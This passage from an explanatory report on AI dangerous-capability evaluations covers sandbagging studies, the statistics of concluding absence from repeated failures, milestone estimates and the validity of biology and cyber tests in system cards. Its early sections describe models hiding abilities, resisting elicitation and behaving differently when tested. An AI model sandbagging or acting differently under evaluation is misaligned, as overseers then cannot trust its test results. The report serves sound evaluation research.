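The project used only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of auditors. Both sandbagging models in the main contest came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

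*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some models trained to underperform resisted reinforcement learning, but that fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability. Drawing out the full ability of such models therefore depends heavily on good examples, and *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* warns that this kind of training may stop working if future models reason in ways that are hard to imitate.

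The newest experiments look for signs of the ability inside the network. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) described a method that compares what happens inside a locked model when it answers normally and when researchers write the start of its answer, which recovers part of the hidden ability. The comparison doesn't use the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, or any examples of the task done well. If methods like this prove reliable, they could help testers draw out abilities for which nobody can write examples.

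### Why training should work, and where it can fail

In all these experiments the researchers made the models underperform. Clymer, in a post for Redwood Research, asks what a developer would have to show about a model that might be underperforming for unknown reasons. Besides sandbagging, a model may retain an aversion to harmful tasks even after its developer has removed its training to refuse, or it may imitate what a person would write when it could do better. The developer may also have caused the problem. Taylor and colleagues note that a shallow attempt to delete dangerous knowledge can merely hide it.

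Ordinary training should get rid of a habit as general as a dislike of harmful tasks, but it may miss sandbagging on just a few important ones. So Clymer considers fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, or on tasks much like it. His argument that this removes underperformance has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
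2. The training penalizes underperformance.
3. When training penalizes underperformance, the underperformance goes away, on the test tasks as well.

The first premise is doubtful when the developer has few training tasks. For example, training on other tasks didn't help with the model that hid its hacking ability. The developer could train on the test task instead, but that may teach the model something it couldn't do before. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2 could learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, but this wouldn't show what GPT-2 could do before that training. The gains of the honest models in the auditing contest show that this problem occurs in practice.

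How much this matters depends on who might use the model. If attackers can fine-tune it themselves, the developer should count any ability the model can gain from a little training. If the weights are secure and the worry is what the model might do unaided, a test result that relies on such training could overstate the danger.

The second premise requires people who can tell good work from bad, or who can do the task well enough to provide examples. People can spend a week judging something that an AI agent produced in five minutes, so Clymer expects general difficulty only with models far beyond human ability, though a model could surpass its graders sooner on tasks that particularly suit it. Barnett and Thiergart's objection about undiscovered kinds of software flaw also applies here.

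Even good examples can hold a model back if its own best methods are different. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something like this when they hid a model's ability to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Correct explanations written for the purpose never restored its full performance, probably because the model had acquired the ability through reinforcement learning, which had improved it more than imitating those explanations could. Examples in the style the model had originally learned restored its performance almost completely. With a real model, testers wouldn't know what that style was.

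The third premise has the most support. Getting a model to stop doing badly on purpose is a simple change, like getting it to stop refusing, and simple changes need few examples. The single-example results fit that reasoning. But training only slightly penalizes a model that rarely underperforms, so it may leave the habit in place, which would matter if one success were enough to cause harm. Developers also can't rely on training to bring out an ability that training didn't directly produce. For example, a future model trained to learn from its experience over a few days of work might also be able to do so over a month. If its developer can't train it over a whole month, the model could easily hide that ability.

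When he wrote the post, Clymer doubted that models could sandbag selectively in this way. But by December 2025, according to Taylor and colleagues, leading models could behave differently when tested and adjust their performance to match a weaker system's. The researchers still thought basic monitoring would probably catch current models doing this. Developers can also look for scores that fall below the trend of earlier models, though the trend is hard to predict for many abilities.

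Clymer thinks a few varied experiments with hidden abilities would do much to support the third premise, because his argument predicts that the cause of the underperformance shouldn't matter much. But the experiments can only test recovery up to a level somebody has already seen. Greenblatt and colleagues could say they had recovered nearly all of a model's coding ability because they could use the password to measure how much it had.

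## What repeated failure shows statistically

Even if testers draw out every ability an attacker could, a model may fail their test by chance. Language models' answers are partly random, so a model can fail a task nineteen times and succeed on the twentieth with the same prompt and tools. If the setup stays fixed, testers can use a run of failures to calculate how high the model's success rate might be.

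### The bound from zero successes

Let $p$ be the probability that the model succeeds on one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually reject any value of $p$ that would give their result less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

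Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 20 failures and no successes, the exact 95% upper bound on a model's success rate is 13.9%, and the rule of three gives 15%. A model that succeeds on one run in eight would still fail 20 times in a row about 7% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate at the same confidence level takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

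The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Whatever the model's true rate, testers who use the formula will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound in a particular case also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

A long run of failures can be strong evidence against a fairly common behaviour but almost no evidence against a rare one. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of prompts for eliciting harmful answers. If all 520 answers are clean, the odds that the model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

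### How many tries the attacker gets

An attacker who can try $k$ times, independently, succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance. Putting the upper bound from $n$ failures into this formula gives

$$1 - 0.05^{k/n},$$

which depends only on how many tries the attacker gets for each run the testers made.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, at that bound |
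|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%, testers need about 58 failures for every try the attacker gets. The last column is a worst case, because the model's real success rate may be zero. It also matters only if the attacker can keep trying after failing. For example, a gang that loses its access to the hospital's network after three failed logins can't make a hundred tries.

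According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), attacks on AI systems that usually fail on a single attempt can almost always succeed if repeated enough, and some systems handle billions of interactions a day. Testing at that scale is impractical, so researchers extrapolate from smaller samples. But if a model has never succeeded, testers have no upward trend to extrapolate, only the upper bound on its success rate.

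The bound also applies only to the model as tested. Ten thousand failures with a poor scaffold are very good evidence about how the model performs with that scaffold, but they don't bound its success rate with a better one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success over repeated tries also doesn't predict or limit what the model could do after more training.

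### When a negative result is underpowered

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers start by assuming that the model's success rate is at least some threshold $p_0$. They conclude that the rate is lower only if they see so few successes that the assumption becomes hard to believe.

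Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate. Zero successes in 299 runs are enough to reject the assumption that the model meets the threshold, but zero in 20 are not, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 20 runs 82% of the time. A test's statistical power is the chance that it rules a capability out when the model really is below the threshold. The 20-run test has no power at this threshold because even zero successes can't rule the capability out, and the testers could have known this before they started.

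Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to rule out success at those threshold rates.

A test with enough runs to rule out a 1% success rate can still have modest power. A model with a true rate of 0.1% will succeed at least once in 299 runs about a quarter of the time, and testers who require zero successes then can't rule out 1%. With 473 runs, they can allow one success at the same 5% error rate, and they would clear this model 92% of the time.

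Testers can use fewer runs if they check the results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how much more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Testers could, for example, compare a success rate of 0.1% with one of 1%. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The testers rule the capability out if the ratio reaches 18 and stop without ruling it out if the ratio falls to about 0.1. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that succeeds 1% of the time and a 10% chance of failing to clear one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. If a model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 18 after 320 runs, about a third fewer than the 473 in the fixed design.

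Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that stopping early reduces the number of runs by up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. The testers have to choose the stopping limits in advance. If they instead recalculate the ordinary bound after every run and stop as soon as they like the result, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

### Testing for many capabilities

Developers usually test for several dangers at once, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly ruling its capability out. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly ruling out at least one capability is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

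Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests gets 0.5% instead of 5%. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 straight failures per capability. The Simes correction is less strict because it uses the ranking of all the results.

Testers don't need a correction if the developer releases a model only when all ten tests rule out the capabilities they test for. If the model has any of those capabilities, the test for that capability will wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time, so the risk of a wrong release stays at 5% or less. The correction matters when people act on each ruling separately, for instance by removing the safeguards against every danger the developer has ruled out.

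Requiring ten rule-outs reduces statistical power, though. If each test independently has an 80% chance of clearing a safe model, all ten will clear it only 11% of the time. A developer with ten small tests should expect to write "we cannot rule it out" fairly often, even about a harmless model.

Doctors and engineers face a similar problem when they monitor a long list of complications or faults that haven't occurred yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) argues that they need probability bounds that hold for all the unseen events together, since even the most likely of them may be missing from the sample by chance.

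### Many runs on a few tasks

Suppose testers choose five hacking tasks from a large family and run a model 20 times on each, and it fails all 100 runs. For each of those five tasks, taken separately, they can rule out success rates above about 14%. They know much less about the rest of the family. Even if they chose the five at random, the model might reliably solve up to 45% of the tasks in the family, since $1-0.05^{1/5} = 0.45$. Running the same five tasks another thousand times wouldn't lower that figure. The rule of three would give a bound of 3% on the average success rate across the family if the 100 failures had come from 100 different tasks, drawn at random and run once each.

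Kaur uses a standard correction for this kind of clustering. If testers make $m$ runs per task, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results on the same task resemble one another, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 runs on each of five tasks and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 100 runs are worth between nine and ten. If $\rho$ is 1, so that the model either always solves a task or never does, they are worth five. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends models that represent the clustering directly.

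The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) groups its test runs by task, and its tasks by broader subject, such as cybersecurity. It warns that ignoring this structure can make a model look more or less capable than it is. *HiBayES* (2025) estimates the variation at each of these levels. It also criticizes reports that claim a model has passed a safety threshold, such as 80%, but don't show whether the result is within the margin of error.

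Testers have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur says that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone, ideally a different person, to start from scratch. Kaur's example of a confusing count is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts led to an answer that was more harmful than a standard refusal, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 answers were more harmful than a refusal. That number would be closer to what users experience.

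All of these corrections assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of some set of tasks. As Barnett and Thiergart note, statistical predictions hold for other tasks from the same set, but real attacks don't come from a test set.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves limits on what testers can conclude about a whole family of tasks. If the environments in which people will use a model are unrelated, the number of samples needed to estimate its performance in all of them grows in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap enough, one well-chosen set of samples can serve for all of them, and the number needed grows much more slowly.

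Claims about every task in a family are harder to establish. A model could be right on all but a few tasks, and testers who see only its answers may have to search much of the family to find an exception. If one task in a million is an exception, they need on the order of a million queries. The proof covers even fairly simple models, and it still holds when testers choose each query based on earlier answers. Wu and colleagues consider a mostly competent model with hidden errors, but a mostly incompetent model with a few hidden successes would pose the same problem. Testers can avoid it only if they know something about how the model's performance on different tasks is related. For example, they might have reason to think that a model that can't do the easy tasks can't do the hard ones.

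### Estimating rare success from milestones

Some dangerous tasks are so long that a model almost never completes them, and thousands of full runs would cost too much. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed splitting such a task into milestones. Testers set up the situation as it would be after each milestone, start the model there, and see how often it reaches the next one. If $p_i$ is the success rate at milestone $i$, the estimate for the whole task is

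$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k.$$

If a task has four milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs on average. If testers instead do 100 runs from the start of each milestone, they should see about ten successes per milestone.

The method also gives a bound when every run fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a case in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had started by assuming that every success rate was equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate of the success rate is 1 in 12 for one milestone and about 1 in 21,000 for all four together. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. Establishing that bound with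 full runs, at a similar level of confidence, would take nearly 10,000 failures instead of 40 short runs. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the success rates for the milestones can be multiplied together.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what the same record shows about an attacker who keeps trying. The answer depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Suppose the attacker must pass four milestones and gets 20 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, success takes four passes in a row, and such a run can start at only 17 of the 20 attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress, the four passes can fall anywhere among the 20 attempts, which allows 4,845 combinations.

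The 40 failures give 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only for up to 10 attempts if the attacker keeps all progress. The first case applies to a gang that defenders throw out of the network after every mistake, and the second to a gang that keeps its foothold.

Both figures assume that the attempts don't fail for a shared reason. Suppose a two-step attack works only if the model recalls an obscure setting, which it does 1% of the time. Testers who start it fresh at each step will measure a 1% success rate at both. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the real chance of completing the attack in two attempts is 1 in 100, because the model passes both steps once it has recalled the setting. The figures also assume that the model can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that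 it does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the ones the testers prepared.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the milestone method on ten tasks that models could complete often enough for a direct comparison. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in the planned order, one of the ten measured success rates fell outside the method's 97.5% interval. When they counted any run with the right final answer, seven fell outside it, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

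The estimates were low because models reached the answer in ways the milestones left out. Real attackers care only about the outcome, so those other routes matter too. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should have favoured the method, and they expect it to do worse on more open-ended tasks. Underestimating a model's ability is the more serious error in a safety claim, and testers can't check the estimates on the tasks that matter most, because models almost never complete them.

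When a model can't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it. The model proposes several next steps, the software ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them, and the expert takes the first one that would make progress. If that step is number $i$ on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even when the model's first choice is right, the estimate halves, so ten such steps in a row cut it by a factor of about 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates. They recommend borrowing better methods for estimating rare events from engineering and physics.

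### Estimates that lag behind ability

Developers also test successive models as abilities grow. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far test results would lag behind those abilities. It places dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and estimates a model's level as the highest that any test detects. It assumes no false alarms, so the estimate is always a lower bound.

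Let $y_t$ be the model's true level at time $t$, $y^*$ the threshold that worries the developer, and $r(u)$ the rate at which the tests detect dangers near level $u$. The tests miss the crossing only if they miss everything between the threshold and the model's true level, which happens with probability

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the detection rate is a constant $k$, the estimate ends up about $1/k$ below the true value. That gap is two points on the scale at a rate of 0.5 and half a point at a rate of 2.

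In one of their scenarios, the threshold is 5, the rate is 0.5 throughout, and models eventually reach level 10. The chance that the tests never detect the crossing is just under 10%. If nobody has built good tests for dangers above level 6, and the rate there drops to 0.1, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in that poorly tested range, the chance is over 80%. The estimate then stops rising because there are too few good tests at higher levels, but the results alone look much like those of a slowdown in the models' progress.

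Bova and colleagues think competition could produce this pattern. Developers would pay for good tests early on and then cut back as they race to release, so the estimates would stay accurate for a while and become badly wrong just after models cross the threshold. The probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured $r(u)$ for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that detection rates would be hard to infer from them. Real dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale.

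One recommendation is to divide a testing budget between dangers just beyond what current models can do and more severe ones further off. A developer that tests only for the nearer dangers may have no tests ready when abilities jump, and one that tests only for the more severe dangers won't see models approaching them.

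## Whether a test result carries over to real harm

Good elicitation and enough trials can show whether a model can do a test task, but not how the task relates to the harm, which is a question about biology or computer security. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls this a question of construct validity, which means that the question stays the same when researchers replace what they care about with a proxy. External validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether the answer also holds for models trained in other ways.

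OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model failed four proxy tests in biology, and the company concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in that field. Astra passed many tests in cybersecurity, where the company did rate it Critical, but some of those passes were weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Four biology tests that Astra failed

A model meets the Critical threshold in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI thinks the main obstacles include coming up with new ideas and designing new pathogens. All four tests concern design, and in each the model must predict laboratory results it hasn't seen.

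| Test | What the model predicts | How OpenAI scores it | Best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell | How well variants of a viral shell package their contents | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Human protein | How single changes to a protein affect its function | $R^2$, averaged over three datasets | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | How well coronavirus proteins allow entry through the receptors of different mammals | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
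| Mutation forecast | Which mutations appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, and in the plasmids evolving with them | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The first two scores are Astra's. The other two come from a helpful-only version, which did slightly better than Astra on those two tests but worse on the human-protein test, where it scored 0.35.

A rank correlation of 1 means the model put every variant in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. The last score improves as the model assigns more probability to the mutations that later appear. If this score uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, the helpful-only model assigned those mutations about a twenty-fourth of the probability that a model at the threshold would have.

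The four margins aren't directly comparable because the scales differ, but the virus-shell margin looks the narrowest. A simple baseline using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on that test, so Astra is about three quarters of the way from the baseline to the threshold.

The thresholds are estimates of how well a dangerous model would do. OpenAI based three of the four on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of those three tests, the mutation forecast, also had a statistical baseline, built from the mutations that recurred in other runs of the experiment. The fourth threshold, for the virus-shell test, came from "internal and external expert guidance". OpenAI says the first three were difficult to set. It describes all four as preliminary and expects to change them.

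The 14 experts could not check their estimates against a model known to be Critical in biology, because nobody has one. Tests for the lower High threshold have a firmer reference point, such as the score of an 80th-percentile expert on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Noise in the measurements also limits how high a model can score. If random error caused a third of the variation in the human-protein results, even a perfect model would score only about 0.67, and 0.40 would be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

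### Whether a constrained task is an easier one

OpenAI explains why a low score on the human-protein test might be reassuring. The model sees results for about half of 411 single changes to one protein and predicts the rest. This task is more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so OpenAI believes that low performance "may indicate limited Critical capabilities". The test is like the pool length in the swimming example, because somebody who can't do the easy swim can't do the hard one.

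The argument fails if a model could do the open-ended task but not the constrained one, which is possible because a constraint can make a task harder. A designer can choose which protein to work on, use everything already published about it, and abandon an idea that isn't working. The test fixes the protein and requires a prediction for every hidden change. OpenAI also kept well-studied changes out of the hidden half so that the model couldn't answer from memory. That makes a high score more trustworthy but a low score less reassuring, because a real designer could use the well-studied changes.

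A designer also doesn't need to be right about every variant. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, and the designer picks the variant with the highest prediction out of 1,000. If the predictions and true values both follow a bell curve, the chosen variant will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than roughly 95% of the variants. A score that averages over all the variants can therefore be mediocre even when the model is good at finding one that works.

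People can also design things without predicting well. OpenAI says that predicting how changes affect a protein "could reduce trial and error", which implies that a team that predicts poorly could do more trial and error instead. Poor prediction slows down a team with plenty of time and laboratory capacity, but may not stop it.

The Critical threshold also covers help to an expert, but in these tests the model works without one. Suppose an expert's predictions would score 0.50 on the human-protein test (an invented figure) and the model's predictions score 0.40. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted combination of their predictions scores about 0.63, which passes the 0.60 threshold that neither reaches alone.

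*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends measuring people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. It defines harmful uplift as the third result divided by the first, so the AI-alone result isn't part of the ratio, which is 1.25 here.

A low score at predicting which proteins bind to a target doesn't rule out an ability to design proteins that do. Astra scored 0.0% on a test OpenAI was retiring, in which the model had to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target. Nearly three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets. The models and tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the 0.0%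 that this family of models couldn't design binding proteins.

The four failures would be more reassuring if scores on the tests clearly rose as models improved. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529. On cell entry, Astra scored 0.42 and Sol 0.43. Only the human-protein test shows a clear gain, from 0.30 to 0.40. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra did about as well as Sol or worse on two sets of biology questions. On the task of reproducing biological AI models from published papers, however, a helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for Sol. Design ability may have barely improved. It's also possible that these scores depend on something a better general model doesn't supply, in which case they might stay low even as the danger grew.

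Even a sound argument about design would leave part of the threshold untested. A model that could run the whole engineering cycle by itself might not need to design anything new, and none of the four tests measures laboratory work or the ability to come up with ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests from OpenAI's next card that go further. In the first, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. In the second, it invents computational methods, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

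Researchers could also check whether a proxy predicts performance on other tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests describing tasks along several dimensions and measuring how similar they are. A proxy would have to predict performance on similar safe tasks, for example with an $R^2$ above 0.25 on new data, before researchers used it to draw conclusions about less similar ones. This would be better than relying on judgement alone, but an $R^2$ of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task is still outside the range of tasks on which the proxy has been checked.

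Failing all four tests should still lower the estimated chance that Astra is Critical, because a model that was very good at biological design would probably have done well on at least one of them. But the tests are less independent than they look, because they all use prediction as a stand-in for design. If a model can design well without predicting well, all four could miss its design ability.

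OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, saw little net progress on the Critical-level tests and thought the model probably wasn't Critical, but wasn't confident of this.

### Passing a test without the ability

A model that was only a table of a test's questions and their right answers would get a perfect score, but it couldn't answer any other question. Testers couldn't use the score alone to tell this table from a model that worked out the answers. To infer from a pass that a model can solve other problems, they have to assume that whatever produced the right answers also works outside the test.

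Nobody thinks today's leading models are look-up tables, but that belief is based on how developers train the models and how the models do on other problems, not on the test result. The rubric for judging studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires researchers to rule out memorization and pattern matching, or at least address them.

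The look-up table's success does set a narrow lower bound on what it can do, since it can answer the questions it contains. Whether that makes it dangerous depends on the questions. A table of working attacks on software that hospitals still use would be dangerous even though it couldn't produce a new attack.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench raises the same issue. The test uses 41 known flaws in the V8 engine. For each one, the model receives the flawed code, a short description and the later fix, and tries to turn the flaw into an attack. It gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks for it if any attempt runs the attacker's own code.

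OpenAI gives an example of how exposure to old flaws might have inflated the score. In one task, Astra had the description and fix for a 2023 flaw but failed to build a working attack on it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run its code. The attack worked, and it would have worked for a real attacker facing the same old software. But the test is meant to measure whether a model can exploit the flaw it receives, which Astra had failed to do.

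A test can also leak part of its own answer. In the retired protein test, exactly one of the five candidates was a true binder, but the testers didn't tell the model how many there were. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a variable name containing "single_true".

The name revealed how many binders there were but not which protein was the binder. If an answer has to name exactly the right set of binders, knowing that there is only one raises the chance of guessing correctly from about 3% (one of 32 possible sets) to 20%. The indicative threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, so the leak didn't inflate its published result, but a later model might have passed partly by reading the name.

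In the other test that OpenAI retired, models designed DNA sequences and other AI models predicted how well the designs would work. The company worried that it would become hard to tell whether a strong model was getting better at biology or copying the scoring model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* had made a related point, calling computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether better scores mean more usefulness in the real world. The new biology tests avoid the scoring problem by comparing predictions with laboratory measurements.

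### Repairing the inference

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had published when it was trained. After the perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built the newer set from V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that reproduces OpenAI's results.

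The fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much memory had helped. The original score gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results by how often the model ran its own code. The newer flaws may also be harder. Comparing the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same new flaws. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as the other model.

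SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, and Sol fully solved 68.7%. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for these scores because the benchmark's creators developed the programs privately. However, the 262 challenges come from only 19 programs, so they provide less evidence than 262 independent trials would.

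A model can still find an unintended way to solve a new problem. ExploitGym, another test of attacking known flaws, counts a success only if the model retrieves a secret created during the run and a second AI system confirms that the model used the intended flaw. This rule is sensible for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but too strict for measuring what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

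Expert review can find problems that automatic scoring misses. On one of its biosecurity tests, SecureBio gave full marks on both criteria to an answer from the helpful-only version of Astra, the first model answer to earn them. Its experts then found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and left open whether the method would work in practice, even though the answer met the grading criteria.

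Experts also corrected the interpretation of Astra's attack on a web browser. They gave the model a goal, the browser's source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, which is the one people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without the second attempt, OpenAI would have had to argue that the missing protections didn't matter.

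### What a success supports

A valid success supports the claim that the model can do the tested task under the test conditions. It supports the claim that the model can cause real harm only if doing that task is enough to cause the harm.

In biology, there is often a large gap between a test result and real harm. OpenAI counts Astra as above the mark on three of the four tests for the High threshold, all of which involve answering questions about laboratory work. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the mark of 80%. It reached 90% only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Counting them may be a reasonable precaution, but the 90% score isn't a lower bound on Astra's ability, because Astra didn't answer the questions it refused.

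The other two passes didn't need that adjustment, but they still concern written questions, and someone who gets good answers still has to do the experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. OpenAI says studies of people working in laboratories may change its decision to treat Astra as High.

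The gap between the test result and real harm is much smaller for the browser attack, since breaking into a browser that people use is already a step in a real crime. The test conditions still matter, because Astra had the source code and could use up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working under it). The security company Irregular ran its own tests and reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and attacking flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

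The successes that OpenAI's experts saw still count, but the failures in Irregular's tests are a reason not to treat those successes as proof that Astra can break into any well-defended system. The criminal gang in the earlier example would also need access to Astra's full cyber abilities and a way to get from the browser to the machines that run the hospital. A successful browser attack doesn't show that the gang could get either.

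## Whether published reports support their inability conclusions

When OpenAI published Astra's biology results, it gave a score for each test and some explanation of what a low score might show. Company reports in 2025 usually gave less. A critic who reviewed that year's reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that most of them didn't support the companies' claims. The companies published scores, many of them high, and then concluded that the model wasn't too dangerous. They seldom explained how the scores supported that conclusion, or what result would have led them to a different one.

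### Strong scores without a stated link

The clearest case is o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Giving that help would have put them over the company's High threshold. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold and didn't explain why.

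These scores don't prove that o3 could help a novice build a weapon, since the tests are closer to simple exercises than to the real task. But they also gave no reason to think that o3 was below the threshold. Calling it "on the cusp" implies that it was, yet none of the four results shows where the threshold is. OpenAI may have had other grounds, such as the impressions of experts who had used the model, but readers couldn't check them. The published scores supported only the conclusion that o3's ability to give such help couldn't be ruled out.

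In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind judged that the model lacked dangerous abilities with biological and similar weapons because it did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the key bottlenecks. As evidence, DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. It also mentioned open-ended testing by experts but reported no findings. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger.

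Anthropic said when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one of its biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule anything out. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same test, but didn't repeat the warning.

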